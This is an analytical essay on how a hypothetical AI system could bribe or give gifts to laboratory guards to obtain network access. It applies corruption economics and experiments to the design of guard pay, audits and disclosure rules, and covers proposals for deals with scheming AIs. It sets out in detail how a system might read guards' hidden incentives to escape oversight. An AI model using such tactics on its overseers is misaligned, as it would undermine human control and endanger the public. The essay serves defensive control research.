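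Unreliable guards alone would barely deter a system that gives up little by providing rewards. In the two-move game, the system gains on average from providing the reward first if more than 1% of guards grant the concession in return, so deterring it also requires that a report leave it worse off. Suppose that every guard who withholds the concession also reports the offer, and that the laboratory then imposes restrictions that reduce the system's payoff by 50. The system's average payoff from moving first is now 100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) − 1, which is positive only if *q* is above 34%.

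### From students to a machine

The students played for small sums, averaging 33 German marks (about €17) for an hour and a half in Bonn. For the reviewer, his daughter's life is at stake. Lambsdorff and Frank cite mixed evidence that people play more selfishly when stakes are higher, which would make betrayal more common in real bribery than in their classrooms. They also ran their game with 40 senior prosecutors and fraud investigators and got similar results, so the pattern isn't limited to students.

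The experiments' findings about officials carry over best, because the guard is human too. He may feel he owes something to a partner who has rewarded him reliably for months, and he may fear a small chance of ruin more than the odds warrant. The behaviour of the students who played firms is a much weaker guide to how a machine would act. A firm that got nothing for its transfer usually offered less in the next round, whereas a system might keep offering if one success would make up for a hundred failures. Expulsion from the game deters a system only if its goals depend on staying in operation. All the players were human, so the experiments also don't show whether people return a machine's favours as readily as a person's.

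The machine may also be the better negotiator. In *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that uses negotiation scenarios from business-school courses, several AI agents matched or outperformed top business students. Bargaining skill could help a system find terms under which both sides want to continue trading, though it wouldn't make the agreement enforceable.

### Paying AI systems for honest conduct

Some AI safety researchers want to use such trades for the opposite purpose, with developers rewarding AI systems for behaving honestly. This is a trade rather than a bribe when the developer has the authority to make the offer and makes it openly. But each side still has to believe the other's promise.

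Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* sets out a detailed plan for deals with an AI that secretly pursues its own goals but has no more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI should expect more capable successors, perhaps with different goals, to replace it, so it may do better by cooperating with humans than by refusing. It could reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security flaws. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI isn't a legal person and can't enforce a contract itself. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools were available to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

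Arrow's paradox applies here too, with the AI as the seller. The developer wants to know whether the AI is misaligned, and an AI that starts to negotiate terms for a confession has already revealed much of the answer. Redwood Research notes that the developer can keep what it learns, whereas the AI by default forgets the negotiation. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes one remedy, which is to instruct the AI to negotiate as if it were misaligned even when it isn't, so that its willingness to negotiate reveals nothing.

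A more basic objection is that the developer has no reason to pay. It controls most of what the AI sees, so it could replace any honest offer with an identical-looking fake, get the same good behaviour and keep the money. According to *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, a rational developer would therefore always fake the deal, and a sophisticated AI would work this out and ignore the offer. This is the same two-move game as before, with the AI moving first.

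Readers of that post replied that a fake good enough to fool a capable AI might cost more than the payment, and that a developer who expects to make many deals has a reputation to protect. Both replies seem right for small, frequent deals. But as one of the readers conceded, reputation matters less if the relationship is likely to end soon after the stakes become large. The largest deals would also be the hardest to believe because, as a commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* objected, no company can guarantee what will happen to its models in the long term, so grand promises might damage the credibility of human promises in general.

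Developers also routinely lie to AI systems in safety tests, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* acknowledges, so an AI may reasonably mistake a genuine offer for another test. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that a company publish a particular string of text and commit to telling the truth whenever it shows an AI that string. The company would filter the string out of ordinary users' messages so that users couldn't imitate the company.

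Small deals that both sides can settle immediately need much less trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends payments that the AI can verify and that nobody can take back, because a company or a government could easily confiscate an AI's savings. In return, the AI can offer evidence of misalignment, which is fairly easy to check, unlike a promise never to seize power. A developer that pays in advance for such a promise is in the same position as a guard who has made an irreversible concession.

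It is also unclear whether payment motivates current models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object openly to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objection to Fish. Transformer also points out that payment could backfire. If a developer offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might conclude that it should scheme and save the evidence.

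An AI that has learned to rely on human promises might also rely on a guard's, which would make a side agreement between them easier to reach. A developer that wants to trade with its AI therefore needs to mark its own offers in a way guards can't copy, and it must control the honesty string as carefully as it controls the network connection.

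## How a real offer changes one guard's incentives

Fraud hurts both the guard and the laboratory that employs her, so both want her to recognise false offers. When a bribe is genuine, their interests differ, because the guard gains from it. To keep the network connection closed, the laboratory has to change what she gains or loses by opening it.

### The smallest bribe a guard will accept

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) gives a simple condition for when a bribe succeeds. In its model, a monitor earns a wage *w* for reporting other people's misconduct. If she hides some, her employer finds out with probability *q* and fires her. She also bears a moral cost, *η*, which differs from person to person and which only she knows.

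An honest monitor gets *w*. A monitor who takes a bribe *τ* gets the bribe, keeps her wage with probability 1 − *q*, and pays the moral cost. She comes out ahead if *τ* + (1 − *q*)*w* − *η* is more than *w*, which simplifies to:

*τ* > *qw* + *η*

Ortner and Chassang show in an appendix that the same condition holds if the two sides bargain before the misconduct. A guard deciding whether to open a network connection is in that position.

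Suppose a guard earns $200,000, has a 10% chance of being caught and feels no guilt. Her threshold is 0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000, so she accepts any offer worth more than that. If the system offers something she values at $10 million, the laboratory would have to pay her $100 million to deter her by pay alone.

The wage in the formula stands for everything a guard would lose if she were dismissed, which may be more than one year's pay. A guard who could never find comparable work again might lose ten years' pay. But the table shows that even this loss would not deter her if the laboratory were certain to catch every guard who took a bribe.

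| Loss on dismissal | Threshold at 10% detection | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (one year's pay) | $20,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $2 million (ten years' pay) | $200,000 | $1 million | $2 million |

The formula assumes that a guard who is caught keeps the bribe. If the laboratory could take it back, she would keep it only with probability 1 − *q*, and detection would deter her much more. A guard with $200,000 to lose and no moral cost would then refuse a $10 million bribe if her chance of being caught were a little over 98%. The laboratory could recover money from a bank account this way, but not a cure or knowledge, because a court can't make the reviewer's daughter ill again, and a guard who has learned a valuable formula still knows it after she is fired.

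The threat of prison can fill part of the gap, but at a 10% chance of detection, the sentence would have to be as bad for her as losing another $99.8 million. People may fear punishment more than this arithmetic would justify, as the students in Bonn did when they faced a 0.3% risk of losing their earnings, but the laboratory would be relying on her to make a large misjudgement.

### The guard's share of the harm

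A disaster caused by the guard's decision would also harm her. Suppose the network connection carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would hurt each of the world's 8 billion people as much as losing $1 million. The total expected harm is $80 trillion, but the guard's own share is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. That raises her threshold from $20,000 to $30,000. If she cares about two family members each as much as herself, it rises to $50,000.

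So self-interest deters her very little, even when the harm is enormous. Concern for strangers could deter her much more. If she gave each stranger's loss one millionth of the weight she gives her own, the losses of 8 billion strangers would together count as much as 8,000 losses of her own. That would add $80 million to her threshold, well above the $10 million offer.

People probably don't feel harm in proportion to the number of victims. The officials in Bonn granted favours just as readily when doing so hurt bystanders. The calculation also depends on the guard's own estimate of the danger. If she believes the system is harmless, both the $10,000 and the $80 million fall to zero. A guard who has just watched a cure work may easily come to believe the system is harmless, though the cure is weak evidence of that.

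### Evidence on pay

Paying officials enough to keep them honest is an old idea. Gary Becker and George Stigler gave it its standard economic form in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). They proposed paying law enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them income. They also wanted recruits to put down a deposit and earn a pension, and to forfeit money if they were dismissed for corruption. With a deposit, the employer doesn't have to fund the whole deterrent, but few guards could put down anything like $10 million.

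Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis (2025), in *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?*, restate the central idea as a formula for the smallest bribe worth taking:

*b* = (*w* − *v*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

An official caught taking a bribe loses both the job and the bribe. The smallest acceptable bribe is therefore (*w* − *v*) × *p*/(1 − *p*), where *w* is the official's pay, *v* is what they could earn in another job, and *p* is the chance of being caught. Suppose a guard earns $200,000 and could earn $120,000 elsewhere. If the chance of being caught is 10%, her smallest acceptable bribe is $80,000 × 0.1/0.9, or about $8,900. Her skills make her cheaper to bribe, because she can easily find another job and so loses less if dismissed.

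The formula implies that higher pay leaves only larger bribes worth taking. This helps a city government, since most bribes are small. It helps a laboratory less, because a system that can design drugs may be able to make a large offer as easily as a small one.

Bris and colleagues tested the idea on 90 Hong Kong government departments, using records of 41,540 complaints and 933 convictions from 1974 to 2019. One to three years after a department's average salary rose by 10%, prosecutions fell by 2%, convictions by 10–18% and the total value of bribes by 4–5%. Because the departments shared one city and one anti-corruption agency, this is better evidence than most comparisons between countries.

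In *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (1997), Caroline Van Rijckeghem and Beatrice Weder found that developing countries with higher civil service pay had less corruption. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because corruption may also cause low pay. A corrupt government may have little money left for salaries, or may keep them low on purpose. Van Rijckeghem and Weder also couldn't establish whether higher pay works by giving officials more to lose if they are dismissed or by making them feel fairly treated. They noted that if officials simply weigh the risks, pay should matter little, since potential bribes are much larger than their wages.

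According to Abbink's *Fair Salaries and the Moral Costs of Corruption* (2002), the two economists later estimated that the salary needed to eliminate corruption would be unrealistically high. Bris and colleagues list the economists' later work among the studies that found no significant relationship between pay and corruption, while others cite it as evidence that better pay reduces corruption.

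#### Buenos Aires and Ghana

The effect of pay also depends on how closely somebody is checking. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tracks the prices that public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies in 1996 and 1997, since a buyer who takes kickbacks tends to overpay. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months of the crackdown, then rose but stayed 10% below their original level.

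Buyers' wages made no difference in the first phase, when audits were probably most intense, but later, hospitals with better-paid buyers paid lower prices. This fits Ortner and Chassang's condition, which multiplies the chance of being caught, *q*, by the wage, *w*. Even a modest wage is enough to deter ordinary kickbacks when buyers are almost sure to be caught, but a high wage deters nothing when nobody checks, because *q* is zero. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, likewise concludes from work on Latin American hospitals that raising pay is likely to be ineffective where officials generally go unpunished.

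Ghana tried a much larger pay rise in July 2010, when the government doubled police salaries, partly to stop officers from taking bribes on the roads. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang measured the result using records from long-haul truck drivers, who wrote down each delay and payment between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The drivers paid an average of 27 bribes per trip, although their papers were in order and the officers had no legitimate reason to charge them.

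Ghana doubled its police officers' pay, and Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared the change in their bribe-taking with the change among officials who did not get that raise, including Ghana's customs officers and the police in Burkina Faso. The Ghanaian police put 19% more effort into getting bribes and took 25–28% more at each stop, or about 25 US cents. They received fewer bribes but collected more money overall.

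Bris and colleagues' formula predicts fewer and larger bribes, but not the extra effort or the higher total. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang suggest that the officers judged their income against a reference point, and that the pay rise moved that point upwards. Whatever the cause, a laboratory can't assume that doubling a guard's salary will make him safer. The comparison is limited because the police demanded money from drivers, while the guard receives an offer he didn't ask for.

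#### Pay and conscience

Higher pay might also work through the moral cost *η*, if well-paid officials feel worse about harming people poorer than themselves. Abbink tested this with a version of the Bonn bribery game. Each favour took 4 talers from each of 12 workers, who did a real task in the same session. The workers earned far less than the officials in one treatment and far more in the other.

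Officials granted the favour in 34% of rounds when the workers were poorer and in 36% when they were richer. With 12 pairs in each version, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it showed no sign of a large one. The officials responded mainly to the firm paying them.

Training may do more for conscience than pay does. The Bush School (2023) at Texas A&M University reports that an ethics course for Ghana's traffic police made officers less willing to behave unethically nearly two years later. The finding concerns willingness rather than bribes taken, but it suggests an employer can raise *η*, which matters more as offers get larger. When *qw* is $20,000, a guard who turns down $10 million does so almost entirely for reasons other than his job.

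### When dismissal comes too late

All these schemes assume that the employer will still be there to punish the official. Hong Kong gives some evidence of what happens when people doubt this. In the years around the territory's return to China in 1997, the link between higher pay and lower corruption broke down. Enforcement didn't change, but Bris and colleagues found signs that the public had feared it would. The link returned once people saw that enforcement had continued.

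A guard who opens a network connection may similarly doubt that he will be punished. By the time anyone finds out, the system might have spread so far that the laboratory has more urgent things to do than dismiss him, or no longer exists. The worst release would therefore bring the smallest punishment. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the laboratory will be able to punish him, his threshold falls from $20,000 to $10,000.

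Firing a corrupt employee also normally protects the employer, because it stops him from doing the same thing again and warns his colleagues. A tax office that fires a corrupt inspector can then reopen his cases. If a guard lets the AI out and the release can't be reversed, the laboratory has no such remedy, so the threat of dismissal is useful only if the guard believes it before he acts.

A delay before the connection goes live would help more, because a colleague who finds the bribe during the delay can stop the release. The delay may not deter the guard, since a $10 million offer is still worth $1 million on average even if there is a 90% chance that a colleague cancels the change.

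### Secret random incentives

If the laboratory can't afford to pay every guard enough, it might keep the system from knowing what each guard would accept. Ortner and Chassang show how this can make bribery harder at lower cost.

Suppose hiding some misconduct is worth $20,000 to a briber, and a report would cost him $40,000. The chance of detection is again 10%, and guards have no moral objection to taking a bribe. If every guard has the same amount at stake, the briber can work out the threshold for accepting a bribe and offer one dollar more. To make that unprofitable, the employer must put $200,000 at stake for every guard, so that the smallest acceptable bribe uses up the whole $20,000.

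Now suppose the employer pays half the guards so that dismissal would cost them $200,000, and the other half so that it would cost them nothing. Each guard knows her own terms, but the briber doesn't. He has two sensible options:

- He can offer $20,000, which every guard will take, but then he has spent everything he stood to gain.
- He can offer one dollar, which half the guards will take. The other half will report him, at an average cost of 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000, and again he gains nothing.

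Neither option would leave him better off, so he has no reason to misbehave. The average amount at stake falls from $200,000 to $100,000, a saving of 50%. If the employer spreads the guards' pay over many levels instead of two, the best distribution lowers the average to about $61,000. In Ortner and Chassang's simple model, the saving exceeds 50% whenever the penalty for being reported is at least twice the gain from misconduct.

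They compare this with a New York police operation called Ampscam, in which officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who can't tell a real inspector from an undercover officer has to worry about every bribe he offers.

If the offer is $10 million and a report would cost the briber $20 million, the best random scheme cuts the average amount at stake per guard from $100 million to about $31 million, which is a large saving but not a useful one.

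#### The order of events matters

The briber in this example has already done something wrong and faces a heavy penalty if reported. A system that asks for network access hasn't misused it yet, so if the guard refuses, the system loses nothing unless the laboratory punishes the offer itself.

Ortner and Chassang's appendix covers this order of events. Random pay still saves money there, but only because the employer lets some bribes succeed. If the employer uses two pay levels and tolerates a 10% chance that the guard grants the concession, it saves 19% of what it would cost to deter every bribe with fixed pay. If it tolerates only a 1% chance, two pay levels save about 2%, and the best distribution of pay saves about 6%. A laboratory that wants to prevent an irreversible release can't tolerate much risk of a successful bribe, so it would save almost nothing.

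If the laboratory punishes the system for refused offers, the best random scheme can deter every offer for less than fixed pay would cost. In the two-move game, the concession was worth 100 to the system, and the laboratory's restrictions after a report reduced its payoff by 50. With those numbers, the scheme costs 1 − 0.5 × ln 3, or about 45%, as much as fixed pay. This works only if the restrictions matter to the system.

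#### When randomness backfires

Random pay can also make bribery easier. Guards differ in their moral reluctance to take a bribe, which a briber can't see, so he is uncertain what a guard will accept even when they all earn the same. Random pay adds to that uncertainty, which can make bribery harder or easier depending on how reluctance is distributed among the guards.

Suppose all guards earn $200,000 and the system makes an offer worth $30,000. Guards who accept risk $20,000, so they come out $10,000 ahead, ignoring any guilt. Suppose also that a net gain of $10,000 wins over 1% of guards and a net gain of $20,000 wins over 4%. If the laboratory instead pays half of them $100,000 and half $300,000, the first group risks $10,000 and comes out $20,000 ahead, while the second risks $30,000 and gains nothing. The second group refuses, but 4% of the first group accept. That is 2% of all guards,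 so the laboratory's risk has doubled even though it spends the same amount on salaries.

In Ortner and Chassang's model, a fixed wage is best when the share of guards who accept rises faster and faster as the offer grows. Random pay is better if the share rises quickly at first and then levels off. An employer rarely knows which case applies, because it can't observe its guards' consciences.

Unequal pay for the same work could also offend the guards and make them more willing to take bribes, so Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely the employer checks each guard instead of how much it pays her. An honest guard loses little when her employer checks her work more often, and a guard can't easily prove to a briber how closely her employer is watching her.

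They also warn employers not to judge a policy by the total number of reports, since more reports may mean more wrongdoing or more honest reporting. But if a small change in guards' incentives leads to more reports before bribers have adjusted, the change has probably helped. A laboratory whose guards start reporting more offers should therefore not assume that its safeguards are failing.

### A system that can guess a guard's incentives

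Secret pay works only while it stays secret, and a very capable system might infer it from clues such as a guard's job title, seniority or way of answering. Ortner and Chassang argue that guards can't perfectly signal their terms, because a guard with little to lose can hold out for a bigger bribe by pretending to have a lot to lose. But that argument doesn't cover what a system can work out without the guard choosing to reveal it.

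Even a slightly better guess breaks the two-level scheme, because the employer has set it up so that the briber only just fails to profit. In the original example, half the guards have nothing to lose. Suppose the system can guess a guard's type correctly 70% of the time. When it guesses that a guard has nothing to lose, it can offer one dollar and succeed 70% of the time. Its expected gain is $20,000 − 0.3 × $40,000 = $8,000.

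The laboratory can restore the deterrent by putting more guards on the expensive terms. In this example, the share of guards on those terms must be at least as large as the share of correct guesses.

| Correct guesses by the system | Guards who need $200,000 at stake | Saving over fixed pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | None |

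So the saving shrinks as the system gets better at reading its guards. The laboratory could keep payroll records away from the system and limit how much guards say to it, but couldn't be sure how much the system had learned anyway.

Clausen and Stapenhurst (2023) propose a cleverer form of secrecy in *Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold 'em Poker*. A developer wants to build on a site, and an inspector may find endangered species there. Permission is worth 1 million Czech crowns to the developer, so a sure reward of slightly more than that would persuade the inspector to report what she finds. To save money, the official who hired her gives her and the developer a secret random number each, between 0 and 1. If she reports, the official compares the numbers and pays the reward to whoever has at least twice the other's number. If neither does, the official pays nobody.

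The inspector and the developer each win a quarter of the time, so the average payout is half the sure reward. The scheme deters simple bribes because each side learns something from the other's willingness to agree. If the developer is keen to settle, the inspector suspects that his number is low, which would make her more likely to win by reporting. The developer reasons the same way about her, so the deal fails.

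A go-between who sees both numbers can undo this by telling the inspector and the developer to hide the evidence whenever neither would win, which is half the time. Clausen and Stapenhurst therefore add a third number, kept hidden by the official, that sets how far apart the other two must be for someone to win. Even the go-between then can't tell who would be paid. They prove that this makes every negotiated deal unprofitable, because the go-between would have to pay the inspector and the developer too much to get them to reveal their numbers truthfully.

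A system that could infer the inspector's number wouldn't have to pay her for it. Suppose everyone knows that she holds 0.8 and the developer holds 0.4. If she reports, she has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth half a million crowns, and he has no chance. Hiding the evidence is worth a million to him, so any bribe between half a million and a million leaves both better off. The hidden third number doesn't prevent such a bribe. The scheme would also pay the briber in some cases where the inspector reports him, and a laboratory may not want to pay an AI in those cases.

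### Remote offers to insiders

There is no documented case of an AI bribing its guard with a cure. In the closest human cases, criminals message employees they have never met and offer them money for access to their employer's systems.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents to copy customer data. The agents could see names, addresses, partial bank details and images of identity documents, but not passwords. The criminals wanted to use the data to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and instead offered a $20 million reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction.

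The breach affected 69,461 people, and Coinbase estimated that it would cost between $180 million and $400 million. Customers who sued alleged that the criminals paid one agent in India $200 for each photograph of a customer's records. If so, the bribes were far smaller than the damage. This can happen because the threshold in the acceptance condition depends on what the agent stands to lose, not on the employer's loss.

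Months before the ransom demand arrived in May, Coinbase's monitoring had caught some of the agents looking at data they had no business reason to see, and the company had dismissed them. This stopped them from copying more, but Coinbase couldn't retrieve the data they had already sold.

An earlier scheme at the American phone company AT&T lasted much longer. From 2012, Muhammad Fahd, a Pakistani citizen, paid call-centre employees in Washington state to unlock phones so that customers could leave the network. He first contacted them through Facebook. According to US prosecutors, he paid one employee $428,500 over about five years, and AT&T lost more than $200 million. In 2021 a US court sentenced him to 12 years in prison. The employees kept working for him because he kept paying, much as the repeated game in the previous section would predict.

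These cases became public because somebody was caught. Employees who quietly refuse an offer, or who accept one and are never caught, rarely make the news, so the cases can't show how often such offers succeed.

Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, has described receiving such an offer himself. In July 2025 a stranger who said he worked for the ransomware group Medusa contacted him on the messaging app Signal. The stranger offered Tidy 15% of any ransom for access to his work computer, and later raised the offer to 25%. He claimed the group could demand tens of millions from the BBC and said Tidy would never need to work again. When Tidy hesitated, the man offered a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000.

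Tidy had told a senior editor and was talking to the man as a reporter, so his behaviour doesn't show how a tempted employee would act. But the deposit was a sensible answer to the problem of who moves first, and it was more than twice the $20,000 threshold of the guard in the worked example. While Tidy stalled, the criminals flooded his phone with requests to approve a login to his BBC account. He called the BBC's security team, who cut off his access to its systems as a precaution. The stranger later apologised for the login requests and said the offer still stood, but after several days without a reply, the stranger deleted his Signal account.

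## Gifts that come with no stated price

Suppose the system never mentions network access. The reviewer asks it about an unrelated drug, and at the end of its answer the system adds a treatment that works for his daughter. This is a *gift*, a real reward that the system gives without stating a condition. The reviewer promised nothing and broke no duty by reading the answer. A month later, he receives a routine request to widen the system's network access.

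The gift could affect his decision in several ways. He may feel he should return the favour even though nothing compels him to, a tendency economists call *reciprocity*. He may like the system more than he did. He may hope for more help, since his daughter's treatment might need adjusting. Or his judgement may shift before he notices, so that he sincerely finds the request safer than he would have a month earlier.

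The hope of more help works much like a wage. Suppose the system gives a guard help worth $500 a week to her. If she reports its misconduct and the laboratory shuts it down, she loses about $25,000 a year. In the earlier example, the threat of dismissal amounted to an expected loss of only $20,000 for a guard with a 10% chance of being caught. So a guard can have a strong financial reason to stay silent even if nobody has offered her anything in return. Researchers have to remove the hope of more help to find out whether gifts also influence guards through obligation, liking or biased judgement.

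### Small gifts in a Munich laboratory

Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, ran an experiment with students in Munich. In each round, a decision maker bought one of two products for another student, the client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs. The decision maker received 20 tokens to choose in the client's interest, whichever product she bought. The producer she bought from earned 16 tokens, and the other producer earned nothing.

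One of the two producers also received an extra token, which he could keep or pass on. If he passed it on, the decision maker got two tokens. He had to decide before he saw either product, so she couldn't infer anything about quality from his gift. Everyone had new, anonymous partners in the next round, and the producers never learned which product she had bought, so she had nothing to gain by favouring the giver.

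The table shows how often decision makers bought from the producer who had the extra token.

| His product, compared with his rival's | No gifts possible | He gave the token | He kept the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 34% | 68% | 21% |
| Worth 2 tokens more on average | 92% | 93% | 56% |
| Worth the same on average | 42% | 85% | 26% |
| Worth 2 tokens less on average | Almost never | 47% | Almost never |
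| Worth 6 tokens less on average | Almost never | 49% | Almost never |

A product worth 6 tokens less than the alternative was the worse choice whatever a person's attitude to risk, and no client wanted it when gifts were impossible. But after receiving a gift worth a tenth of her pay for the round, the decision maker bought it for her client about half the time.

Producers earned more by giving. A producer who kept his token earned 1 + 0.212 × 16 ≈ 4.4 tokens a round on average, while one who passed it on earned 0.679 × 16 ≈ 10.9. Decision makers also punished producers who could have given and didn't, and a producer with the better product lost more than a third of his sales this way. A guard who has come to expect gifts might likewise turn down a safe request because the gifts have stopped.

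In another version, the decision makers bought for themselves instead of for a client. Gifts still had some effect, but when the giver's product was worth 6 tokens less, fewer than 5% bought it. The students were much freer with the client's money than with their own. This is discouraging for a laboratory, because a guard who opens a network connection bears only a tiny share of the possible harm.

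These results come from few people. The main version had 24 decision makers, who each made 20 choices. The American Economic Association reported in *You owe me* (2017) that the published study had 740 students. That study reached the same main conclusion.

### A gift works even when its purpose is obvious

The decision makers knew that the gifts were meant to influence them. Asked how far they agreed that the producer wanted to influence them, they answered 1.42 on average, on a scale from 1 (fully agree) to 6. They also knew that the gifts had worked. They estimated that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64.0% of the time, and the true figure was 63.9%.

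They judged other decision makers a little more harshly, guessing that those people had served their clients only 57.9% of the time. The gap is much wider among doctors. In a 2001 survey that Malmendier and Schmidt cite, 39% of medical residents thought drug companies' gifts affected their own prescribing, and 84% thought they affected other doctors.

Of the 24 decision makers, 15 admitted that the gifts had strongly influenced them. About two-thirds of those 15 strongly agreed that they liked a gift-giving producer more than his rival, but only a fifth strongly agreed that they felt obliged to buy. Liking may matter more than a conscious sense of obligation. Either way, a laboratory can't protect its guards just by teaching them that gifts have a purpose.

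A gift like this one is also no evidence of the giver's character. Suppose some producers are kind and others are selfish. A selfish producer keeps the token only if giving it would raise his chance of a sale by less than 1/16, or about 6 percentage points. In the experiment, giving it raised the chance by 47 points, so a selfish producer who understood the decision makers would always give it. The same is true of the correct cure discussed earlier, which a hostile system has as much reason to deliver as a harmless one.

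Malmendier and Schmidt point out that standard theories of altruism and fairness can't explain what the students did. Whichever product the decision maker bought, one producer got 16 tokens and the other got none, so a person who cared equally about everyone would have done her best for the client. They propose instead that a gift creates a bond. In their model, a person who receives more than she expected from someone gives that person's interests more weight.

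A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the decision maker gives every other person's payoff the same weight, α, and that a gift multiplies the giver's weight by *k*. Buying his product moves 16 tokens to him from his rival and costs the client an average of Δ tokens. She buys it if:

16 × (*k* − 1) > Δ

If the product is worth 6 tokens less, *k* has to be above 1.375, so a modest bond is enough. When she buys for herself, the loss counts in full and the condition becomes:

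16 × α × (*k* − 1) > Δ

If α is 0.1, *k* now has to be above 4.75. People who would never pay that much for a friendship themselves may still let a client pay for it.

For a guard, Δ is what she *believes* the laboratory would lose. If she thinks a connection is harmless, Δ is zero, and any bond at all is enough to change her decision. But the model also requires her to care whether the system gets what it wants, and a person may care much less about that for a machine than for a fellow student, or not at all.

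### Disclosure, size limits and a share of the profits

Governments and professions often respond to gifts by requiring people to disclose them. Malmendier and Schmidt tested this by letting clients see who could give a gift, who gave one, and what the decision maker bought. The decision makers knew the clients could see this, but still bought from the giver in 65% of rounds, compared with 68% when the client saw nothing.

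One possible exception is when the giver's product was worth 6 tokens less, where disclosure went with a fall from about 49% to 25%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 12 decision makers in this version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The working paper concluded that disclosure and size limits "are not effective", while the published version, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), says only that they may be ineffective.

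Disclosure can even do harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. These estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from other students who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, others when it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates exaggerated more when the experimenters disclosed this incentive to the estimators. The estimators discounted the advice, but by too little, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

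The researchers suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. An adviser may feel free to look after himself once he has given a warning, or he may exaggerate more because he expects people to discount what he says. A guard who declares a gift and then approves the request anyway could do either.

The client in Munich could see that the decision maker had received a gift, but couldn't dismiss or overrule her. A laboratory can do both, so when a guard discloses a gift, it should take the decision away from her. If it only files the disclosure form, it has little reason to expect any benefit.

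Another common rule limits the value of gifts. When Malmendier and Schmidt tripled the gift to six tokens, decision makers bought from the giver in only 50% of rounds, compared with 68% for the small gift. The drop was smaller in the published study, where recipients of the larger gift were 22% less likely to favour the giver, according to AEA. One possible explanation, based on the bond model, is that producers passed on the large gift 92% of the time, so it was no surprise and earned them less credit. The large gift may also have looked more like a bribe and made some of the students wary.

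The results don't show that large gifts are safe. The large gift was worth less than a third of one round's pay, far less than a cure for a sick child. And in a field study by Armin Falk that Malmendier and Schmidt cite, the larger gift worked better. A charity sent letters to about 10,000 people, and donations were 17% more frequent with a small gift than with no gift, and 75% more frequent with a large one. The results do undermine the idea that gifts below some limit are too small to matter.

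Giving the decision maker a stake in the client's result worked better. In one version of the Munich experiment, clients could offer her 10% of their profits. When they did, gifts no longer helped a producer whose product was worth 6 tokens less. But only about a quarter of clients made the offer. When a client could have shared profits but didn't, decision makers bought the much worse product from a producer who gave a gift 67% of the time, more often than when no client could share profits.

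A laboratory that pays its guards a bonus for sound decisions should therefore pay it to all of them, because a bonus that guards know about but don't receive may be worse than none. The laboratory also has to know which decisions were sound. The clients' profits were easy to count, but the harm from an unsafe connection might appear only after the laboratory has paid the bonus, or when no one is left to pay it back.

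### When the judge keeps every bribe

A second experiment led to nearly the opposite conclusion about why people favour those who pay them. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2018), in *Bribery*, had pairs of participants compete for a prize by writing jokes. A referee picked the winner, and each writer could send her a bribe along with a joke.

In one version the referee kept only the winner's bribe and had to return the loser's. In the other she kept both bribes, whoever won. A referee who wants money should favour the higher bribe in the first version but has no reason to in the second, because the money is already hers. A referee who wants to return a favour should favour the more generous writer in both.

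Bribes distorted the referees' choices when the referees kept only the winner's bribe, but had no influence when they kept both bribes. Another experiment in an Indian market gave the same result. The researchers concluded that the referees acted out of greed rather than reciprocity.

The Munich experiment implies that a gift can sway a guard even when the system asks for nothing in return. Systems that give rewards away are therefore a concern, as well as those that give them only in exchange for concessions. The experiment didn't test conditional rewards, so it gives no reason to think they are weaker than gifts.

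The number of givers may explain much of the disagreement. Both joke writers could pay the referee, so her obligations to them may have cancelled out. Malmendier and Schmidt let only one producer give in each round because they expected that two gifts might cancel out. A guard usually deals with one system, and no rival offers her a second cure. Her position here is closer to that of the decision maker in Munich, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that its guards will be as indifferent to gifts as the referees were.

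The two kinds of reward also differ in what the guard can report. If the system offers a cure in exchange for network access, she can report the offer to her employer, and by the earlier calculation it is strong evidence that the system is hostile. If the system gives her the cure and asks for nothing, she can truthfully report only that it was helpful. A rule that requires guards to report only offers would not cover such a gift.

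### Judging before learning of the reward

The decision makers in Munich could say how often they had let their clients down, but other people persuade themselves that they have been fair. Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Bribing the Self* with advisers who recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on the recommendation.

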